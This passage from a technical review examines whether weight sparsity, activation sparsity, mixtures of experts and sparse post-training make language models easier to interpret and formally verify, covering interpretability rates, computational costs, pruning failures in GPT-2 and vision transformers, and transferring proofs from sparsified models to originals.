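The robust rate is the most trustworthy of the three. It counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text meets the threshold and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight's score would be. Most of the dense models' apparent successes fail this test. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with 47% in Pythia, where the results depended heavily on the choice of text.

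The different columns also explain some of the discrepancies between reported figures. The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the results for one sample of new text. The July abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models. That range doesn't match any column, but it lies between the single-sample results and the robust rates, so it may come from an intermediate standard or a different selection of weights. The robust rates of 9.6% and 15.0% are the safer figures to use.

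Weights with large effects are more likely to be interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 are robustly interpretable. The dense models have very few weights with effects that large.

When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with four language models writing the functions, the share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points. The ranking of the four transformers stayed the same, both in these repeats and when the researchers changed the threshold. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage.

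### What the readable weights do

Describing single weights can capture distinctions that a label for the whole neuron misses. In the Python model, one neuron responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the procedure described each one separately. Some weights matter for one-digit tokens, and others for two-digit or three-digit tokens.

Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't indicate whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also use up to eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The procedure also examined the two neurons that detect quotation marks at the start of this circuit. Most of their input weights had clear descriptions, but one that feeds the single-quote neuron scored only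 0.34. Even in the circuit that researchers understand best, some connections lack a good explanation across all kinds of code.

In Drori's sparse model, one neuron with 86 nonzero input weights responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest weights. Six respond to verbs of speech, three suppress verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure. A reader can reasonably ignore them, but a proof has to bound their combined effect unless someone sets them to zero and shows that the model still works.

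Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't show what it computes in those cases. A function can pass while accounting for only three-quarters of the weight's effect on average, but a proof must cover the rest and the worst case. On the other hand, the method misses some weights that may have simple explanations, because short Python functions can't easily express ideas like "this word refers to a person". Removing one weight at a time also underestimates the importance of weights that duplicate each other, since the model can lose either one without much harm.

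### How much remains unexplained

The two designs have different weaknesses, but the results of both favor sparse training. Drori's sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, and one of these sparse models had more than six times the dense model's share of robustly interpretable weights. The second result involves no pruning, so flaws in pruning can't explain it. It is therefore fairly likely that sparse training makes a model easier to read, even though some of the circuits researchers extract from it are misleading.

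Most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation. By the robust measure, 85% remain unexplained in the Python model and about 90% in Drori's sparse model. By counting the zeros, which make up 98 to 99% of the weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation.

Counting the zeros is reasonable for a proof, because a proof can ignore them. At the rates for Drori's two models, the dense version of a matrix with a million weights would have about 985,000 unexplained weights. The sparse version would have 20,000 nonzero weights, of which about 18,000 would be unexplained, roughly 54 times fewer. The zeros alone would reduce the number by a factor of 50, so nearly all of the benefit comes from having fewer weights rather than from being able to explain the ones that remain.

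## What sparse training costs in capability and computation

A sparse model predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size, and matching the dense model's predictions takes far more computation. A person or an AI system must still read the circuits, which are larger for more complicated behaviours.

### Better predictions or smaller circuits

To measure how sparsity affects capability, Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against the average number of edges per circuit, for models with an L0 of 0.9 million to 14.8 million. With the total number of weights fixed, lowering L0 makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so choosing L0 means trading one against the other. Widening the model while keeping L0 fixed improves this tradeoff, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

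A wider model can compute anything that a narrower one with the same L0 can, because training could simply leave the extra neurons unconnected. It also has more places to put its nonzero weights. Recording which of N weights are nonzero takes about

L0 × log₂(2.72 × N/L0) bits.

Specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.8 million bits if the model has 10 million weights in total, and 11.4 million bits if it has a billion. Training a larger model therefore allows more choice in where to put the nonzero weights, which can help fit the data. Each neuron also has fewer inputs when the same number of nonzero weights is spread across a wider model. If 40,000 nonzero weights connect 2,000 channels to 2,000 neurons, each neuron has 20 inputs on average, but if they connect 4,000 channels to 4,000 neurons, each has only 10.

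The returns from making the model larger diminish, however. A tenfold increase in size adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, but running the model on ordinary chips takes about ten times as much computation. Gao and colleagues varied only the width, keeping the number of layers constant, and measured circuits on 20 simple Python tasks. The curve improved over the range they tried, but it could flatten in larger models or look different for harder behaviour.

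Training for longer doesn't improve the trade-off between loss and circuit size, because it generally enlarges the circuits as it lowers the loss. The main remaining way to improve both is to make the model wider, and this width is why sparse models need so much computation.

### Why a model full of zeros is expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The sparse model needs more because the chip normally multiplies by the zero weights too, even though they contribute nothing. Suppose a dense model with 2 million weights predicts as well as a sparse model with 500 million, of which 1 million are nonzero. The chip performs 250 times as many multiplications for the sparse model as for the dense one, although the sparse model needs only half as many.

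The chips that run language models get most of their speed from circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's widely used H100, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block can measure up to 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights, so there are practically no empty blocks to skip.

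The chip's ordinary cores can skip individual zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. In theory, they should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the real threshold is below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory takes time. Their sparsest models are well below that threshold, so a large saving is possible in principle. Gao and colleagues still think sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, even on a chip designed for sparsity. Such a chip would have to route every weight to its own destination, and the wiring would take up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

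Some chips do speed up sparse weights if at least two in every group of four are zero, but they can at most double the speed. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports measured speedups from 1.16 times for small batches to 2.00 times for large ones on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, using matrices the size of those in a language model with a billion parameters. When Gao and colleagues tried this pattern, they generally gained less than the twofold limit. The pattern also lets the chip skip only half of the weights, although 99.9% of the weights in their sparsest matrices are zero.

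Training has a further problem, because the gradients stay dense. For a layer that computes y = Wx, each training step needs three large multiplications:

y = Wx, dx = Wᵀdy, and dW = dy xᵀ.

Here dx, dy and dW are the gradients for the input, the output and the weights. Better software could speed up the first two multiplications because they involve the sparse matrix W, but the third does not. If all three take equally long, training would be only three times as fast even if the first two took no time. The training step discards most of dW when it sets all but the largest weights to zero, but the software has to compute dW to determine which weights are largest. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this selection or spreading it over many steps.

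The optimiser's state is dense too. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, so training a model with a billion weights means holding about three billion numbers in memory, even if only a million weights end up nonzero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, the models trained noticeably worse.

Starting from a dense model adds computation. If L0 falls linearly over the first half of training, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average over the run. Even a perfect chip for sparse matrices could therefore reduce computation by at most a factor of four compared with training a dense model of the same width. This extra computation may be avoidable, since Gao and colleagues reached a similar final loss in some experiments that reduced L0 within the first few steps.

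Finally, many neurons die during training, but the chip keeps computing them. Gao and colleagues hope better ways of restarting dead neurons will reduce this waste.

It is unclear how much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation is permanent. Gao and colleagues wrote some faster routines but didn't use them throughout training, because rebuilding their code around them would have slowed the research. They consider the remaining software problems solvable. The largest reported speedup for this kind of training seems to be only about threefold, in Drori's replication code.

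### How far the method has scaled

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a later survey, Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge and list unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, so they propose a series of interpretable models that would eventually be as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could continue a passage or answer a short question, whereas today's best models can work through long programming projects on their own. Even if researchers completely understood a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, they would still not understand many of the abilities that make current models worth verifying.

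Training a sparse model to match GPT-3, which dates from 2020, would also be expensive, though a large company could afford it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If the estimated ratio held at that size, which nobody has tested, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶.

### The work of reading the circuits

The time needed to read circuits is harder to express as a ratio. A researcher took about a day to read the nine-edge string circuit. At that pace, a circuit with 1,000 edges, which is within the usual range for the automatically pruned circuits, would take almost four months. This estimate is rough because a large circuit could be easier to understand than its size suggests if many of its edges do similar jobs, or harder if its edges interact.

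Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if everything else went well, and that people may need AI systems to understand them. They also say that such models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more computation or more readers would not help.

Explaining a sparse model's weights automatically takes further computation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used 100 candidate explanations per weight because the share of weights they could explain stopped rising at about that number. Scoring each candidate takes two runs of the sparse model over a body of text. A model with 10 million nonzero weights would therefore require a billion explanations and two billion scoring runs. They examined a sample of weights, which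 is enough to estimate how many are interpretable, but a proof would need to account for all of them.

### Sparse activations are cheaper

Keeping the weights dense and making the activations sparse takes much less computation than making the weights sparse. If a neuron is off for a given token, the software can skip all the weights that carry its output. Those weights sit next to each other in memory, so ordinary chips can skip them far more efficiently than zeros scattered through a weight matrix.

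In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2 billion parameters, using ReLU neurons and a small L1 penalty on the activations. In a model with 5,632 neurons per MLP layer, fewer than 30 were active for an average token, compared with 911 without the penalty. Accuracy on seven standard tests hardly changed. With new chip software, the 2-billion-parameter model trained 21.9% faster than its dense counterpart, but the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, trained 1.5% slower.

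So this kind of sparsity can reduce computation instead of requiring 100 times more. But Cetin and colleagues were aiming for speed and didn't test whether the neurons became easier to understand.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did test this, on 35 small models trained to write children's stories. In each MLP layer, only the K most active neurons keep their values and the rest become zero. The models have five layers and 256 residual channels. Korznikov and colleagues varied K from 8 to 64, with a set of dense models for comparison, and varied the number of neurons per layer, which is M × 256, from M = 1 to M = 64. They fitted this law to the results:

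loss ≈ 1.696/(M^0.038 × K^0.015).

According to the law, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues think this suggests that very sparse, interpretable transformers may be able to predict as well as denser ones.

The figure of 2.3 understates the penalty for sparsity, because a model with K = 64 is already sparse. The main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, needs layers eight times as wide as the dense model that matches its loss, which has M = 4. Its MLPs also take about four times as many multiplications, since the software has to compute the input of all 8,192 neurons in a layer to find the eight most active. The law's fit is also loose relative to such small effects. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, but the actual loss is 1.466, and that error is more than half of the increase the law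 predicts when K falls from 64 to 8.

Still, a fourfold increase is much smaller than a hundredfold one, and the sparse model's neurons are much easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison at equal width matters most because it shows that the improvement comes mainly from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

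For 14 of 15 individual predictions tested, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons was enough to give the right word at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median was 12. A circuit for one prompt is easier to find than a circuit for a whole task, and these circuits leave attention out.

Widening the model also has limits here. Korznikov and colleagues regularly restarted neurons that had stopped firing, but 22.9% were still dead in the widest model with K = 8, compared with 3.5% in their main model.

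Sparse activations help a proof most when the input is known, because then only eight neurons per layer matter, each with 512 weights. A proof about many inputs at once has to establish which neurons could be active for any of them, and there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight neurons from 8,192. Each neuron also takes input from all 256 channels through dense weights, so small errors in the channels can add up, which sparse weights prevent.

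The inactive neurons are exactly zero, which avoids a problem with an older activation function, the softmax linear unit. That function only weakened the less active neurons. Barez and colleagues explain that this made more neurons readable, but the weakened ones still responded to several unrelated things, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

### Sparse outputs from a dense network

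Making a network's final output sparse can leave its capability almost unchanged. CLIP models turn images and captions into lists of numbers, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP with an output 72 times wider, with 55,296 features, and applied a ReLU to it so that no feature could be negative. Without the extra width, the ReLU made the model worse.

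They trained two sparse versions and compared them with a dense model:

| Model | Features active | Image classification | Fine-grained classification | Finding the image for a caption | Finding the caption for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 41.8% | 57.0% |

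The sparse models classify images about as well as the dense one but are worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. Their conclusion that interpretability and performance can improve together is fair for classification, but matching gets worse as the features become sparser. Memory also limits how much the models can be widened, since 72 times was the most that fitted in the chip's 80 gigabytes.

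This approach does very little for verification. The features are easier to label, but an ordinary dense network computes them, and a proof about the output has to account for that whole network.

### Mixtures of experts

Developers already use one form of sparsity because it saves computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this as the dominant way to scale language models. If it also made models easier to understand, developers would get that benefit without using more computation or giving up capability.

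Toy models suggest that dividing a network into experts might reduce superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of features. The mixture-of-experts networks had less superposition than a dense network with the same total number of weights, and adding more experts reduced it further. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The dense network reconstructed its inputs better, which somewhat weakens their suggestion that interpretability need not reduce performance, although the gap nearly closed as the number of experts grew.

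Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect the concept from a single neuron. The classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense models, especially when the router picked a smaller share of the experts. A mixture that uses 1 billion parameters per token also scored higher on this test than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

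The method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with more experts had more chances to contain a good match. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The advantage may be real, but these comparisons probably overstate it.

Each expert is still a dense network, so a proof has to bound nearly every weight in the experts that the router might select. Gao and colleagues would like to make the experts themselves weight-sparse. They suggest that such a model could have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition, because it would use only some of them on each input.

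## Making an already trained model sparse

Developers have already paid to train their dense models, so removing connections from one should cost far less than training a sparse model from scratch. In one attempt, two weeks of further training on a single chip removed more than 99.5% of the attention connections in a language model with 7 billion parameters and hardly changed its predictions. Ordinary pruning, which deletes weights or neurons, has worked less well. It left an image model's computation no simpler, and it made GPT-2 consistently wrong on a task it used to do well. Each of these methods produces a different model, and a proof about the new model doesn't automatically hold for the original.

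### Closing the links between tokens

An ordinary attention head takes at least a little information from every earlier token, because softmax never produces a share of exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on each link between two tokens. If qᵢ is the query of the token that reads and kⱼ is the key of the token it reads from, the gate is 1 (open) with probability

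1/(1 + e^(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

and 0 (closed) otherwise. The head's output is then

outputᵢ = Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ × shareᵢⱼ × vⱼ,

where the shares are the usual softmax shares and vⱼ is the value at token j.

Suppose a head has 64 channels, and the query's products with two tokens' keys are 8 and −8. Dividing these by the square root of 64 and applying softmax gives shares of 88% and 12%. The gates open with probabilities of 99.97% and 0.03%, so the head almost always takes 88% of the first token's value and nothing from the second. The layer still uses the old queries, keys and values, so the pretrained weights fit it without changes. The gates disturb the model at first, but it recovers within a small number of training steps.

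The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities. Draye and colleagues minimise this sum on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a limit, τ. In practice, training minimises

expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

and keeps adjusting λ. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training closes more gates. With a fixed λ, researchers have to guess how much capability a penalty will cost. Here they choose the cost in advance, and training finds the λ that matches it. An extra term penalises differences between the new model's predicted probabilities and the original's, which makes training more stable.

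### Nearly the same predictions from 0.4% of the links

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, training all of its 124 million weights, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For OLMo, they trained a compact set of adjustments to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. This took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on one H100 chip. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo 0.44%.

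The paper describes the models as retaining their original loss, which is nearly true. The limit on loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. Rising to these limits is like giving the correct next token, on average, 2% less probability in GPT-2 and 4% less in OLMo. OLMo did about as well as before on a range of standard tests.

In GPT-2, 0.22% amounts to fewer than ten links per head over a 64-token text, so most heads do nothing at most tokens. An ordinary GPT-2 head's attention shares must add up to one, so it can't do nothing, and many heads direct much of their attention to the first token. This pattern almost disappears from the later layers of the sparse model, presumably because a head can close its gates instead.

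Since 64 tokens is short, Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. They gave a dense and a sparse version the same further training and tested both on retrieving information hidden in a long text. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. On two such tasks, it succeeded 91.9% and 92.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense version.

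### Smaller attention circuits

To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank the attention heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the highest-ranked heads, froze the others, and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the preference.

One prompt contained a string of letters followed by the start of the same string, so the model had to copy the next letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for this and the sparse version needed 9. The sparse version's heads mostly attend from each token to one earlier token at a fixed distance, a well-known mechanism for copying. On four other tests, such as choosing the right name in a sentence or completing a function's documentation, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

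The number of heads is a fairer measure than the number of links, which favours the sparse models much as counting edges favoured the weight-sparse ones. The sparse models keep only one link in 230 to one in 450, but their circuits have at most 97 times fewer links than the dense models' circuits, so they take up a larger share of their model's links.

Another case study traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Draye and colleagues trained auxiliary networks to re-express what the MLPs compute as readable features, then identified which attention heads connect the features for "large" to the prediction. In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of the effect, and all five copy directly from "large" to the last token. In the original model, the same share takes more than forty heads. Across ten such analyses, reaching 90% of the effect took 3.4 times fewer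 heads on average in the sparse model. Each analysis also took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

The clearest example is a four-layer toy model that learned to add two-digit numbers under a similar penalty. Its first layer attends to the two digits being added, and its second layer attends to a carried digit only when there is one. A model trained without the penalty also adds correctly, but it spreads the information across all the tokens.

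### Sparse links are not sparse weights

A link between two tokens may be present for one text and absent for the next, but the weights are the same for every text. Draye and colleagues left nearly all the weights nonzero, including those that compute the queries, keys and values. The MLPs also stayed dense, although the further training changed their weights.

Like sparse activations, closed gates help most with a proof about a single text. To show that a gate stays closed across many texts, a proof needs an upper limit on the product of a query and a key. Dense layers compute both, which can make this limit loose. If the product is −8 on a typical text but the proof can only show that it lies between −30 and 14, the gate might be open. If gates open randomly, the proof can also give only a probabilistic guarantee, unless developers replace the random draw with a fixed cutoff.

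Barez and colleagues say the main limitation of attention-sparse training is that it requires fine-tuning a trained language model. For verification, the dense weights are a much bigger problem. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with weight sparsity, which would address this.

### A vision transformer with more modular weights

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang tested whether ordinary pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, also produces the smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found in models trained to be sparse. The main model, DeiT-III, is a transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and zeroes the lowest-scoring weights. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes over the training images, and gave an unpruned copy the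 same extra training to separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining.

| Measure | Original | Retrained, not pruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | about 0.2 points larger | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
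| Accuracy kept after ablating 10% of nodes at random | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

To measure modularity, Zhang sorted the units of each MLP into 12 groups and calculated how much connection strength crosses between groups. The score is the difference between this amount and the amount after shuffling the positions of the weights, so a higher score means the groups are more separate. Most of the added modularity comes from which weights Wanda removed. When the shuffles kept the zeros in place, the 70% pruned model scored only 0.33.

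Each circuit covers the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as "American alligator". Zhang adapted Gao and colleagues' search but guarded against two of the problems that Drori had found. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and normalisation could not amplify what remained after the other nodes were removed. Zhang also compared circuits only at sizes where they matched their models equally well. Without the limit on normalisation, the original model's circuits lost much more accuracy than the 90% pruned model's, which would have made the pruned circuits look smaller.

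With the precautions, pruning made the circuits slightly larger. They contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes as before.

The size of these circuits means little unless they capture something real. To test this, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored the pruned weights in a single class's circuit. Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring that class's circuit brought it back to 92%. Over 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

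Pruning can still make proofs faster, as it did for the power-grid classifiers, but a person who wants to understand the vision transformer has just as many nodes to read. The pruned models are also more easily disturbed (see the last row of the table), so a proof may need tighter bounds on everything it leaves unexplained.

### GPT-2 with its circuit in place and its answers reversed

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and checked what happened to a circuit that researchers already knew well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads or whole MLP neurons, chosen either at random or by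 the size of their weights, and did no retraining. These are their results after removing 30%:

| What they removed | Right name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. Removing neurons by weight size gives a lower perplexity than removing random heads, but it leaves the model far worse at choosing the right name. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so a score of 17.7% means that the model systematically picks the wrong one.

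Only neurons were missing, so all 26 heads were still there, and a check that looked only for the circuit's parts would have passed this model. But the heads were reading the wrong information. One of the main name movers gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Together, the name movers had added 3.58 to the right name's lead, and now they subtracted 1.10 from it.

The cause of the reversal is less clear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, which they think help the heads locate each name, but the procedure they describe removes the neurons with the smallest input weights. Heavier pruning raised accuracy from 33.7% with half the neurons removed to 42.2% with 70% removed, apparently because little signal remained toward either the right or the wrong answer.

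The result also depends on the task. To choose a year later than a given one, GPT-2 relies mainly on its MLPs. Removing the same 30% of neurons cut accuracy on that task from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the attention heads, chosen by weight size, left it at 66.1%.

The study pruned one small model crudely, with a single random seed, and the resulting perplexity of 74.6 was already a clear sign that something was badly wrong. It doesn't establish that a well-pruned model with normal perplexity would have a hidden reversed circuit. It does show that an average over ordinary text can rank two models in the opposite order from a test of a particular behaviour. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports a related problem when developers round weights instead of deleting them. Averages may be a poor guide partly because pruning doesn't affect all features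 equally. In three families of language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rarely active features survived much better than frequently active ones.

### Why the results differ

An attention gate can close for one sentence and open for another, so it can remove a link only for the inputs where the model works well without it. Deleting a weight or neuron removes it for every input, including the few where it matters. This difference probably explains much of why Draye and colleagues could remove so many links with so little loss of performance.

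Retraining also matters. Draye and colleagues trained the gates and the weights together, for 400,000 steps in OLMo and 1.2 million in GPT-2, so the model could move a computation into a few heads while the links in other heads closed. Zhang's method chose which weights to zero and then trained the rest for about 80,000 steps. The surviving weights could adjust, but no deleted weight could return. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain the model, so it could not adjust. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that formed without it. Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their method lets zeroed weights return throughout training.

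The studies also differed in how they protected the model's performance. Draye and colleagues stopped closing gates whenever the loss reached a set limit. For GPT-2, that limit was 0.02 above the starting loss. Zhang fixed the share of weights to remove and accepted the resulting accuracy. The GPT-2 pruning study did nothing to protect the model's predictions, and the reversed model's loss was about 1.9 higher than the original's, though the two were measured on different text.

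No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The studies also measure circuits differently. Draye and colleagues compared their sparse models with the originals, not with dense models that had received the same extra training. Zhang found that retraining alone changed the selectivity of single neurons about as much as pruning did. But retraining hardly changed circuit size, so it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 61 heads to 9.

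### A proof about the sparse model covers only the sparse model

Suppose someone proves that a sparsified classifier, g, always recognises a certain handwritten 7, even after small changes to the picture. Whether the original network, f, also does so depends on how far apart the two can be. If every score in f is within τ of the same score in g, for every picture that the proof covers, then

lead of the 7 in f ≥ lead of the 7 in g − 2τ,

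because the 7's own score may be τ lower in f and its closest rival's may be τ higher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use this rule to transfer guarantees from pruned networks to the originals. If the proven lead in g is 1.5 and τ is 0.5, the lead in f is at least 0.5. If τ is 0.8, the proof implies nothing about f.

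A similar average loss is no substitute for τ. OLMo's loss rose by about 0.04 per token, which could mean that every prediction became slightly worse, or that 99 predictions in 100 stayed the same while the correct token became 55 times less likely in the remaining one. Yet according to *SimCert* (2026), people mostly judge the damage from pruning by testing, without formal guarantees.

To find τ, one could bound each network's output separately and subtract, but this is wasteful. If one network computes x and the other 0.98x, with x between −1 and 1, separate bounds allow a difference of 1.98, although the real difference never exceeds 0.02. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, instead follow both networks together and bound the difference at each layer. For a layer with weights W in the original and V in the pruned network, and inputs h and g,

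Wh − Vg = W(h − g) + (W − V)g.

The term W(h − g) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W − V)g is the effect of the weights that pruning removed or retraining changed. A proof about the original model therefore still has to bound the worst-case combined effect of the small weights that pruning removed, just as it would without the sparse model.

This can still be worthwhile when the networks are small and similar. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's collider, Teuber and colleagues' program was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general verifier. But bounding the difference did not help them prove that two networks always choose the same class, because even a tiny difference can change the answer near a tie. So they also prove a weaker property, which requires agreement only where a network is confident enough.

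*MUC-G4* (2025) found that parts of a proof about the original network carried over less well to pruned networks than to networks with rounded weights, probably because pruning changes which neurons are on more than rounding does. All of this work concerns small networks, and nobody seems to have bounded the difference between a language model and its sparsified version.

An explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original either. Draye and colleagues compared the most important attention heads in the dense and sparse GPT-2 on two tasks and found that only 40 to 50% were the same. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They regard this as a sign that the method works, since they want the model to find a simpler way of doing the task. But the sparse model's circuit may be a mechanism that the original doesn't use. Relating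 the two models would require further tools, such as trained bridges between them or decompositions of the dense weights.

Developers could avoid the problem by deploying the sparsified model and proving properties of that model instead. This is more realistic for Draye and colleagues' models, which lose very little capability, than for weight-sparse transformers. Developers would then have to repeat any safety tests they had run on the original, because some behaviours may be lost even when average loss changes little. Draye and colleagues sparsified models trained only to predict text, and they leave combining the method with the later training that shapes how a model responds to requests for future work.

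## Using sparse models and sparse decompositions to explain dense models

Removing connections from a trained model changes the model. Researchers can instead keep the dense model intact and explain it with something sparse, either a separate weight-sparse transformer tied to the dense one or a rewriting of the dense model's own weights. Both approaches partly work on small models, but they match the dense model only on average, not on every input. It is also unclear whether an ordinary model contains a small sparse mechanism. In a tiny language model that researchers took apart to check, the connections that help prediction outnumber the model's parameters.

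### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues took an already trained dense model and trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside it. Before every attention layer and every MLP, a bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values.

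A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the residual channels of another working model. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the dense model's activations at one point in the network, but not how the model computes the activations at the next point from them. The sparse model's weights are a possible description of that computation.

Let hᵢ be the dense model's residual stream before half-layer i, let sᵢ be the sparse model's, and let Eᵢ and Dᵢ be the encoder and decoder there. Training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss:

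translation loss = Σᵢ [error(Eᵢ(hᵢ), sᵢ) + error(Dᵢ(sᵢ), hᵢ)]

dense-to-sparse loss = Σᵢ KL(y, the sparse model's output when it continues from Eᵢ(hᵢ))

sparse-to-dense loss = Σᵢ KL(y, the dense model's output when it continues from Dᵢ(sᵢ))

Here y is the dense model's own output, and the error is a normalised squared difference. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The translation loss alone could be low even if a bridge lost a small but important signal. If the quote type accounts for 1% of the squared activations, a bridge could lose it and still be 99% accurate. The other two terms penalise this loss because the hybrid model would then close strings wrongly.

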